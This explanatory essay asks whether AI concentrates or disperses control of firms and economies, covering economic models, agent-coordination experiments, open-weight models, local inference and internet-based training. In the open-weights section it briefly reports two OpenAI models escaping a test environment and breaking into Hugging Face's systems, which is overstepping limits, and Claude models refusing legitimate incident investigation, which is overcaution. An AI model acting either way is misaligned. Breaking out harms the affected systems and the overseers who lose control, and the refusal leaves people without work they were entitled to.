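An example shows where the 3 comes from. Suppose a little more effort by one manager adds $60 when she and headquarters run her café together and, because α is 0.2, $12 when she runs it alone. The Shapley formula gives the joint case a weight of one-sixth and the solo case a weight of one-half, so a manager who owns her café expects 60 ÷ 6 + 12 ÷ 2 = $16 from these two cases. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses the $6, but coordination multiplies the other $10 by λ. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership when λ is above 1.6. The formula also includes the case in which all three cooperate, but its value to her is the same whoever owns the cafés.

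A headquarters with many branches may have the information and still be unable to digest it. If there are N branches and headquarters can process only K of them, central ownership does better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The middle column of the table shows this for ten branches with α = 0.2. More processing capacity makes the condition much easier to meet.

| Branches headquarters can process (K) | λ needed in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model | λ needed if neglected branches keep their ordinary value |
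|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The fall from 6.2 to 1.24 depends partly on a harsh assumption. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's equations, if headquarters owns a branch but cannot process its information, the branch's manager adds nothing by working with headquarters. In real coffee chains, neglected branches usually keep making sales. The last column changes only this assumption, which makes the effect of better processing considerably smaller but does not change its direction.

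Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They guarantee that central ownership is better when λ is above the threshold, but it may also be better below it, because headquarters works harder when it owns more. A chain with λ at 1.3 could therefore still be better off centralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig identify what matters but don't estimate λ or α for real firms, so we can't tell from their model which firms are past the threshold.

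In the model, managers also cannot work together without headquarters. This excludes the alternative Hayek cared about most, in which separate people coordinate through prices. AI could make it cheaper for two cafés to trade staff or surplus milk directly, but the model does not include such trades.

### Knowledge that moves outwards

AI may also move know-how from headquarters to local operators. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the paper, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's head office often holds the hard-to-explain skills in marketing and supply, while its manual already spells out many local decisions. A café owner whose AI can forecast demand and manage stock may no longer need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move this way, but expect the gains from coordination to favour central decision-making where branches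 depend heavily on one another.

Goldfarb's other example is online platforms such as Shopify, which give millions of small sellers tools for payments and logistics. The sellers make their own commercial decisions, but a platform that can close a shop or raise its fees still controls the means of carrying them out. Control can therefore stay concentrated even when decisions are dispersed. Goldfarb says that competition among several AI models would limit how much power their developers could gain this way.

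Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list further reasons why decisions might stay local:

- Some knowledge resists recording, such as a reading of someone's mood or experience of very rare cases.
- Messages take time, so a rover on Mars has to steer itself, and trading programs work best close to the exchange.
- Contracts between machines would still leave gaps, and an agent might need authority of its own when something unforeseen happens.
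- Law may require a licensed doctor or pilot, restrict the pooling of data or block a merger.
- People may simply want a human judge or coach.

They expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy, although they allow that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. The shrinking is plausible where the reason is a technical limit. But better models would not by themselves change the law or what people want, so those two reasons could last as long as voters and customers care about them.

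### Evidence from firms

The paper's best examples of centralisation date from the 1980s. Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops through a system at headquarters that told managers when to mix dough, which biscuits to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

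Most of this evidence concerns earlier information technology. Retail concentration is also a poor measure of who makes the decisions, since a large chain can give its managers wide discretion and many chains grew by buying competitors. The paper's only example of a language model in charge is an Anthropic experiment in which the model ran a small shop and failed to make a profit.

Earlier technology did not always favour headquarters either. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* followed 3,017 firms from 2010 to 2019. Managers' share of the workforce fell after firms adopted software for organising shared work, in line with a theory that such tools also let subordinates decide more for themselves. A 2014 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, cited in Farach's *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), helps explain the mixed record.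 It found that information technology moved decisions down the firm and communication technology moved them up. AI can serve as either, since it can answer a branch manager's question or send her results to head office.

Newer research finds that companies become flatter after they adopt AI. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used the online résumés of 7 million employees to estimate the number of job layers in more than 3,100 American public companies. The average was ten, and companies that adopted AI later removed layers. But the number of layers doesn't show who makes the decisions. One manager may be able to supervise fifty people because they need little supervision or because software monitors them.

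In Farach's model, this flattening has a limit. If each subordinate takes up a tenth of a manager's time, she can supervise ten people. AI may eliminate the routine part of that work, but if each subordinate's most consequential decisions still take 2 per cent of her time, she can never supervise more than fifty. Farach assumes that such a minimum exists and has not measured it. If it does exist, it also limits how much the people at headquarters can decide themselves, and they must leave the rest to the people below them or to the AI.

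Block, the American payments company, plans to do without permanent middle managers. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha, an adviser at the investment firm Sequoia, describe the plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. An AI "world model" would track what everyone is building and what is holding them up, so that employees could act without waiting for instructions. Munis (2026) notes that the essay came out weeks after Dorsey cut the company's staff by 40 per cent. Employees might well gain freedom in their daily work, but they would also depend on one system's picture of the company, and whoever configures that system could influence all their decisions at once. Dorsey and Botha say the change is at an early stage and parts of it will probably break.

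*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes a less appealing possibility, in which firms train employees mainly to carry out a central AI system's decisions and employees have less autonomy. Few studies have directly measured who decides what after a firm adopts AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on records from ChatGPT's business customers, leaves the effects on how firms are organised to future research. Even a clear correlation between AI adoption and centralisation would be hard to interpret, because firms that are already centralised may be keener to automate. A theoretical model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim, described by Knowledge at Wharton, suggests that they are.

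### One agent for everyone, or one each

If individuals do get capable AI of their own, their agents will have to deal with one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings where users' requests competed for something scarce. Researchers shared a budget of AI tokens, programmers queued to merge code before a release, patients sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed joint food orders or bookings.

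The coordinator did better than teams of separate agents in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result on the token budget, while the teams achieved 30 per cent. On the code queue, the figures were 92 and 81 per cent. For joint orders and bookings, coordinators met one user's particular request about twice as often as teams did. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 82 per cent of agents acted in teams of four, but only 25 per cent did in teams of sixteen.

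The clinic comes closest to Hayek's problem of scattered knowledge. When patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's teams succeeded in 92.8 per cent of cases and its coordinator in 96.8 per cent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the coordinator still succeeded in 92.6 per cent of cases, but the teams in only 56.9 per cent. This gives limited support to central decision-making, because the coordinator handled every call and so received the knowledge that Hayek thought a planner could not get. He complained that economists who start from such a position "assume the problem away". The result is much more relevant to an office where every message already passes through one system than to an economy.

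Fairly simple rules closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's teams improved from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, while its coordinator had scored 84.3 per cent without the extra instructions. In the joint orders, the researchers retried the Opus 5 runs that had failed. With a check that stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 45.5 per cent when nothing was changed and 47.4 per cent when only a lead agent could pay. A lead agent did help on the token budget. When told to rank jobs by value, it beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, even though users kept their own agents.

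The agents in the experiment had to negotiate over how to share tokens, with no price to show how badly others needed them. Letting them bid would be a fairer test of decentralised decisions. The scoring on the token budget also rewards total value, so a coordinator can do well by dropping one person's job to benefit the others, and somebody has to decide whose job counts for more.

### From economic to political power

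Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways in which economic centralisation could lead to political centralisation. Large firms have more money for lobbying and more to gain from it. Research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, found that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. That research does not measure what AI adds. Companies whose AI systems search, summarise and select what people read also gain influence over public debate. Over a longer period, people who expect machines to do the thinking may invest less in their own education, which could weaken civic participation, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this an open question.

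They think the political danger depends more on whether those in charge are accountable than on centralisation itself. Efficiency in their model means a larger total surplus. Legitimacy depends instead on whether people have good reason to accept the authority of whoever makes decisions about them, which usually requires some way to challenge those decisions and replace the decision-maker. A central system might allocate hospital beds better than ward staff do and still lack legitimacy if patients could not appeal or find out why they were refused a bed. In the model, headquarters and the managers choose the ownership arrangement together before anyone invests, but employees and citizens seldom have a say in this when a company or ministry centralises its decisions.

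In his essay, Hayek also valued the price system partly because it lets people choose their own pursuits and use their own knowledge freely. An AI planner that matched the market's output would answer his objection about information but could still leave people with less say over what work they do.

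## Do open weights and local machines disperse control?

A café owner may make all her own decisions and still rely on an AI model that its developer can withdraw, change or make more expensive. If the weights are open, she can keep a copy. How much that protects her depends on how good the model is, whether she can get a machine that runs it, and who will produce a better model next year.

### What a downloaded copy changes

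Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer switch it off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists other powers the developer permanently gives up, including monitoring how people use the model and deciding who may have it. This loss of control is dangerous if the model is effective at cyberattacks. But a hospital that has built its records system around a model can be sure nobody will retire the model while the hospital still needs it.

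A closed provider can also change how its model behaves without telling customers. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A downloaded model, by contrast, stays the same until its owner changes it. She can retrain it on her own data or remove its tendency to refuse certain requests.

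Safeguards can make AI models refuse legitimate work. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. It then turned to an Nvidia-compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

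People who run their own copy of a model also keep their requests private, whereas renters expose theirs to the host. Renters do benefit from competition among hosts, which should keep prices near the cost of computing. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* cites a Linux Foundation estimate that closed models cost about six times as much per call as open ones of similar quality. It also says the payments company Stripe cut its costs of running models by 73 per cent after moving to open ones. But a licence can limit this competition. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026). Seven hosts were already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and most charged the same price.

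### How far behind are open models?

A private copy of an open model is a poor substitute if closed models are far better, so several organisations measure the gap. They usually express it as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed model was about as good as the open model they are testing.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the leading models day by day. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fitted a trend to the length of the tasks that models can complete. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, scores them on an index whose contents he keeps fixed. Head Topics'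 *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, gives his results up to December 2026.

| Evaluator | Open models tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | about 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
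| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open models up to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, in Head Topics | Kimi K3.1 Pro, late 2026 | General | 64 days |

The estimates differ partly because developers can train for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42 and 78 per cent.

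Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag also rests on a generous test, which counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher outright. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models, and most of these comparisons leave those models out.

The lag of open-weight models shows no obvious steady trend. In Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. AISI did find the gap in cyber skills narrowing from the 6–10 months it had been through most of 2025. Even a constant lag could become more serious, because each month of delay means a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster.

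These figures compare open models only with the best closed ones. A ranking in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (July 2026) put K3 third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of the best from SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Anyone with enough hardware could soon download a model better than those most American developers were selling.

### Which machines can run them?

The largest open models need far more memory than a personal computer has. The weights alone take up, in bytes,

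number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Engineers often round weights from 16 bits to 4, which saves three-quarters of the memory but loses some accuracy. A small model with 8 billion weights then needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB). A model with a trillion weights needs 500 GB.

| Model | Weights | Memory at about 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
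| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | An Apple M4 Max computer with 128 GB |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Two Nvidia B300 chips, with 576 GB between them |
| Kimi K3 | roughly 3 trillion | 1,560 GB | At least eight Nvidia GB300 chips |

The memory figure for K3 is the size of the file Moonshot published, according to Tom's Hardware, and the number of weights follows from that size. Every model needs extra memory for the conversation.

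A household can run a small model for little more than the price of electricity, and someone with a good gaming computer can run a better one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. But on Mozilla's September 2026 chart, the best open model that fits on one graphics processor scored 40, 23 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one server was 10 points below it.

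A medium-sized firm could buy a server for a trillion-weight model, but with far fewer simultaneous users than a host, it would pay much more per answer. Most firms would probably do better to rent a large open model, keep the option of changing hosts, and run a smaller model on their own machines for confidential work and emergencies.

States can afford to run K3 themselves. Mozilla's suggested setup for serving it uses 64 or more accelerators, which is small for a national computing project. A ministry with such a cluster could keep using K3 whatever Moonshot decided, though it would still depend on the chipmakers.

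### How much work can a local model do?

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 models small enough for local machines, defined as those using no more than 20 billion weights for each token. The models answered about a million standalone questions. Nearly half came from real ChatGPT conversations, nearly half from a collection of reasoning problems, and about 38,000 from academic tests. A chat answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. Answers to the other questions had to be correct.

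The best local model of 2025, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 23.2 per cent for the best of 2023. It did much better on chat (88.9 per cent) than on the reasoning problems (64.9 per cent). Few households have a computer with enough memory to run it, but most could run a model with 8 billion weights that averaged 57.5 per cent.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report a higher figure, 88.7 per cent, which is the share of questions that at least one of the local models got right. In practice, nobody knows in advance which of 20 models to believe. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, 20 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer

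1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent

of the time, and two of the four sets of questions were tests of this kind. The result for the best single model is a better guide to what a local machine can do.

Local machines also use more energy for the same work. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as Apple's M4 Max when each handled one request at a time. Handling 64 requests together raises the energy efficiency of data-centre chips by another factor of 11 to 20.

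Combining local and remote models is more promising. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million questions, with software sending easy ones to small models on Apple computers and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. If the software chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, the cost fell by 59 per cent and energy use by 64 per cent compared with sending everything to the large model. An office set up this way would also cope better with an outage, because its local models could still answer most of the easier questions.

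The study mainly covers single questions, and its closed models date from October 2025. By late 2026 many businesses were giving AI agents jobs that last for hours, where an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. An investor told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries. Even if that is right, the other 5 per cent could be the queries that matter most to the business.

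### Who pays for the next model?

Spending suggests that customers do value the hard cases more. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4 per cent of the revenue. The revenue figure is rough. It matches a Linux Foundation count of sales on OpenRouter in mid-2025, but that count would miss customers who buy directly from a developer. We would also expect open models to bring in little revenue because any host can serve one without paying the company that trained it.

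Companies that give their models away have to fund them some other way. Alibaba can use its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. They presumably expect large profits later, which Z.ai may struggle to earn if it keeps giving its best work away.

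Distillation is one way to make the next model cheaper. A developer sends a better model a very large number of questions and tasks, records its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This lets it skip some of the expensive trial and error that the better model's developer went through. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

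In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese developers and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, CyberScoop reports. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Mozilla's report calls this allegation "asserted, and unshown".

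Copied answers may not be "the core". MeriTalk gives the agencies' total as billions of tokens, while developers train large models on trillions, so copied answers can be only a small part of what these models learn from. They may still be very valuable in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason and carry out long tasks, because good examples are scarce.

If distillation does explain much of the catching up, open models depend on the closed ones they compete with. Anthropic or OpenAI could then widen the lag by checking customers' identities more strictly or offering their best models to fewer people. FuneralAI concedes part of this in *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a satirical Chinese blog post from September 2026, noting that Chinese models with scores close to Fable 5's appeared only after Fable 5 did.

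### Reliance on Chinese developers

Mozilla counted seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August 2026. That popularity gives their developers much less power than a closed provider has, because neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can remove a copy of Qwen from a server in Ohio. But the developer decided what the model learned and what it avoids saying, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of those choices. CAISI found censorship and security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in 2025. The owner of a copy can retrain it to correct such problems, but has to notice them first. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted disclosed enough about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

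Some organisations avoid Chinese models altogether. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on the Chinese model Qwen, but Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* also quotes people whose employers ruled it out for branding or compliance reasons. These employers have alternatives, though usually weaker ones. Amazon's open model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out, according to Raschka's figures. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, can run on a single B300 chip.

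Any of these developers could stop releasing weights. Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open models before 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba kept its largest model closed in 2025 but announced in 2026 that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max. Moonshot still publishes its weights, but under a stricter licence than before.

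People who already had copies of open models could keep using them if releases stopped, but the copies would become outdated. If the best open model was four months behind when releases stopped, it would be about 16 months behind a year later, unless its users improved it themselves. That gap would hardly matter for sorting invoices. It would matter much sooner to a bank that uses an open model to find weaknesses in its own software, because attackers might have newer tools.

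### The letter of July 2026

Worries about Chinese models led some in Washington to call for restrictions. FuneralAI says the release of K3 prompted the American government to plan limits on companies' use of open models. More than 270 companies and organisations responded on 24 July 2026 with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The letter argues that open weights let firms and universities use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task or being locked in to one provider. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". The signatories admit that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need capable models too, and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine. They want the government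 to expand access to computing, fund shared data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also ask it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws.

Most of the letter's signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the machines. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models, so they depend on other companies giving weights away. Uber, DoorDash and Spotify would like cheaper AI, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in many small firms that build on open models. OpenAI also signed, though it keeps its best models closed. Anthropic did not sign. Signing did not commit anyone to releasing a model.

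Self-interest does not make the letter's arguments wrong, and the one about lock-in is convincing. Its claim that open weights create rivalry among chipmakers is weaker. Open weights may help AMD or Google win business from Nvidia, since the owner of a model can adapt it to any chip, but they do nothing to create competitors to ASML or TSMC.

Most replies to the letter's general position have concerned security. Brookings backed open models in August and opposed a ban on Chinese ones. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI argues that developers should not release dangerous capabilities because attackers adapt faster than hospitals can.

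### Is a good-enough model enough?

Konwinski, who co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, two of the letter's signatories, does not think releasing weights is enough. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only if a few companies let them. He argues that the internet stayed open because particular people chose to build it on protocols anyone could use. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a research commons with its own large computers and top researchers. He concedes it could not match the biggest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to ideas those laboratories overlook. Such a commons would probably trail the frontier too, but unlike releasing weights, it would train people who understand advanced models and do not work for the companies that sell them.

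*All Watched Over*, a Windows on Theory essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more pessimistic about the technology. In the 1970s hobbyists took computing away from the owners of mainframes by making machines small and cheap. Barak argues that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because developers make models more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity in ever larger data centres. He fears that power could become concentrated by default, but insists that this is not inevitable, because voters and institutions can choose to give up some efficiency to keep power divided.

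Saad-Falcon and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Personal computers spread once they were good enough for what people wanted, without having to outperform mainframes. Both accounts can be right, because the best models keep growing while the machine needed for any fixed level of ability keeps shrinking. The café owner only needs her copy to be able to plan a menu. But success in a contest, such as cyber defence, scientific competition or war, depends on being better than the opponent, so a private copy that is six months old may give its owner little power.

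The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, raises the different objection that open weights are not democratic control. *Open (For Business)* (2023), by AI Now's Sarah Myers West, its co-founder Meredith Whittaker and David Gray Widder, argues that even very open AI leaves the computing power, the data and the main development software with a few large companies. Those companies also benefit when outsiders improve their tools for free. The paper describes the supply chain fairly, but it understates what a customer gains from being able to leave a provider. Its argument is strongest on whether control is democratic. If a city council runs an open model on its own servers to assess housing applications, no foreign company can change the rules, but the applicants have no more say in them than before unless the council gives them one.

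## Can a large model be trained without a single owner?

People can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but somebody still has to train the next one, which normally takes thousands of chips in one data centre. Several groups want to train models on machines that belong to many different people and exchange data over the internet. They have trained a 72-billion-weight model this way, using roughly a thousandth of the computation that went into a leading commercial model of 2025.

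### Why training needs fast links

During training, a model predicts the next token in a batch of text, and software calculates how to adjust each weight to improve the predictions. To speed this up, developers put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and divide the batch among the groups. The groups average their adjustments before starting the next step, which keeps the copies identical.

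Servers in a data centre can average this often because they exchange hundreds of gigabits a second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousandth as much. Many homes upload even more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) by the ordinary method would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits a second.

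### Averaging less often

The best-known remedy comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Their method, short for Distributed Low-Communication, repeats the same round many times:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy for several hundred steps in the usual way.
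3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends out the differences.
4. The sites average the differences, and a second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so plain averaging would reduce the weight to 0.93. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, so it moves the weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.

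A model with 10 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-a-second connection takes 160 seconds. If a training step lasts 10 seconds and the sites exchange weights after every step, they spend 94 per cent of their time waiting. If they exchange weights every 500 steps, they train for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, which adds about 3 per cent to the total time. At 60 megabits a second, though, each exchange would take 44 minutes and add 53 per cent.

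Sending smaller messages helps when connections are slow. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded them to 2 bits each, and saved most of what they left out for later rounds. This makes each message 146 times smaller than a full set of changes at 4 bytes each. In the example above, which uses 2 bytes per weight, the same method would cut the upload from 44 minutes to under 40 seconds.

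At first, communicating less did not seem to reduce quality. In DiLoCo's main test, eight sites finished with a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for an ordinary run that used the same amount of data and computing. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) But that model had only 150 million weights, and the largest in the paper had 400 million. Later tests that Epoch AI cites suggest that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computing by a third. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one data centre.

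### Splitting the model

DiLoCo requires every site to have enough memory for the whole model and the extra numbers that training keeps for each weight. Each participant in Covenant-72B therefore needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. *Orion-100B* reports that renting eight of them costs about $50 an hour. Cruz wrote that paper for Macrocosmos, which is developing a rival method.

The alternative method divides the model's layers into consecutive stages and gives each machine one stage. The first machine processes the text and sends its intermediate results to a machine with the next stage, and so on. Corrections then travel back through the stages in reverse order. Pluralis, a start-up, used seven stages for a model with 8.6 billion weights, so a contributor could take part with a single 24-gigabyte graphics card.

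Machines now have to exchange data constantly. In Pluralis's model, the intermediate results for one passage of 4,096 tokens come to 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that these results always fit into about one-hundredth as many numbers. Machines also spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the calculation within them.

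If no participant holds every stage, nobody can take a complete copy of the model. Pluralis argues that contributors could then own it collectively and keep its value among themselves, which would give them a reason to train another. The company has a stake in this argument. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $7.6 million from investors including CoinFund and Union Square Ventures. A serious drawback of this kind of shared model is that members who dislike the network's rules cannot leave with a copy. Being able to do so is the main protection that open weights provide.

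### How large are the runs?

The table covers the main runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. Figures marked "about" in the last column are based on the common estimate of six operations per weight for each training token.

| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | Machines | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100 chips | 6 × 10²² |
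| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | about 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | On average 17 groups of at least eight B200 chips | about 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 60 contributors' machines at a time, plus Pluralis's own | 3 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100 chips in five data centres | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

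Orion-100B has the most weights but used the least computing. Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days to save money. At the 9,000 tokens a second that Cruz reports, training on a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years. Pluralis has since trained a 13-billion-weight model on 62 billion tokens. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes that run as a systems test.

Covenant-72B is the most convincing of these models. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent, and Consilience scored 24.2, about what guessing would achieve. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6 on MMLU but did better than Covenant-72B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 84.3 to 80.6. Covenant-72B shows that strangers can train a competent model together, but because Llama 2 came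 out in 2023, the comparison doesn't show that they can train a modern one.

Pluralis compared its run with a centralised one and found that the two learned at nearly the same rate. But the centralised run used the same compression and covered less than half as many steps, so the comparison gives little indication of how much the compression itself impairs learning. Pluralis-8B also got 63 per cent as much training out of each unit of hardware capacity as a cluster of H100s would, so it needed about 1.6 times as much capacity for the same speed.

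Nearly all these figures come from the organisations that ran the projects. Covenant AI and Macrocosmos also built their systems on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, and news of a record-breaking run can raise a token's price. Covenant AI published its model's weights, so outsiders can repeat the tests. Claims about cost need more caution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) finds that the industry has concentrated on showing that decentralised training is feasible and has not yet rigorously compared costs. Cruz, for example, points out that the 16 scattered A100s needed for one copy of Orion's model cost $20 an hour, against $50 for Covenant's eight B200s, but going by the chips' rated speeds, the B200s do about 3.6 times as much work for 2.5 times the price.

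### How far from the frontier?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used a thousandth of the computing used to train the biggest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will catch up this decade, and the 2026 runs in the table support that view. The largest of them, Covenant-72B, is no bigger than the top of the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs.

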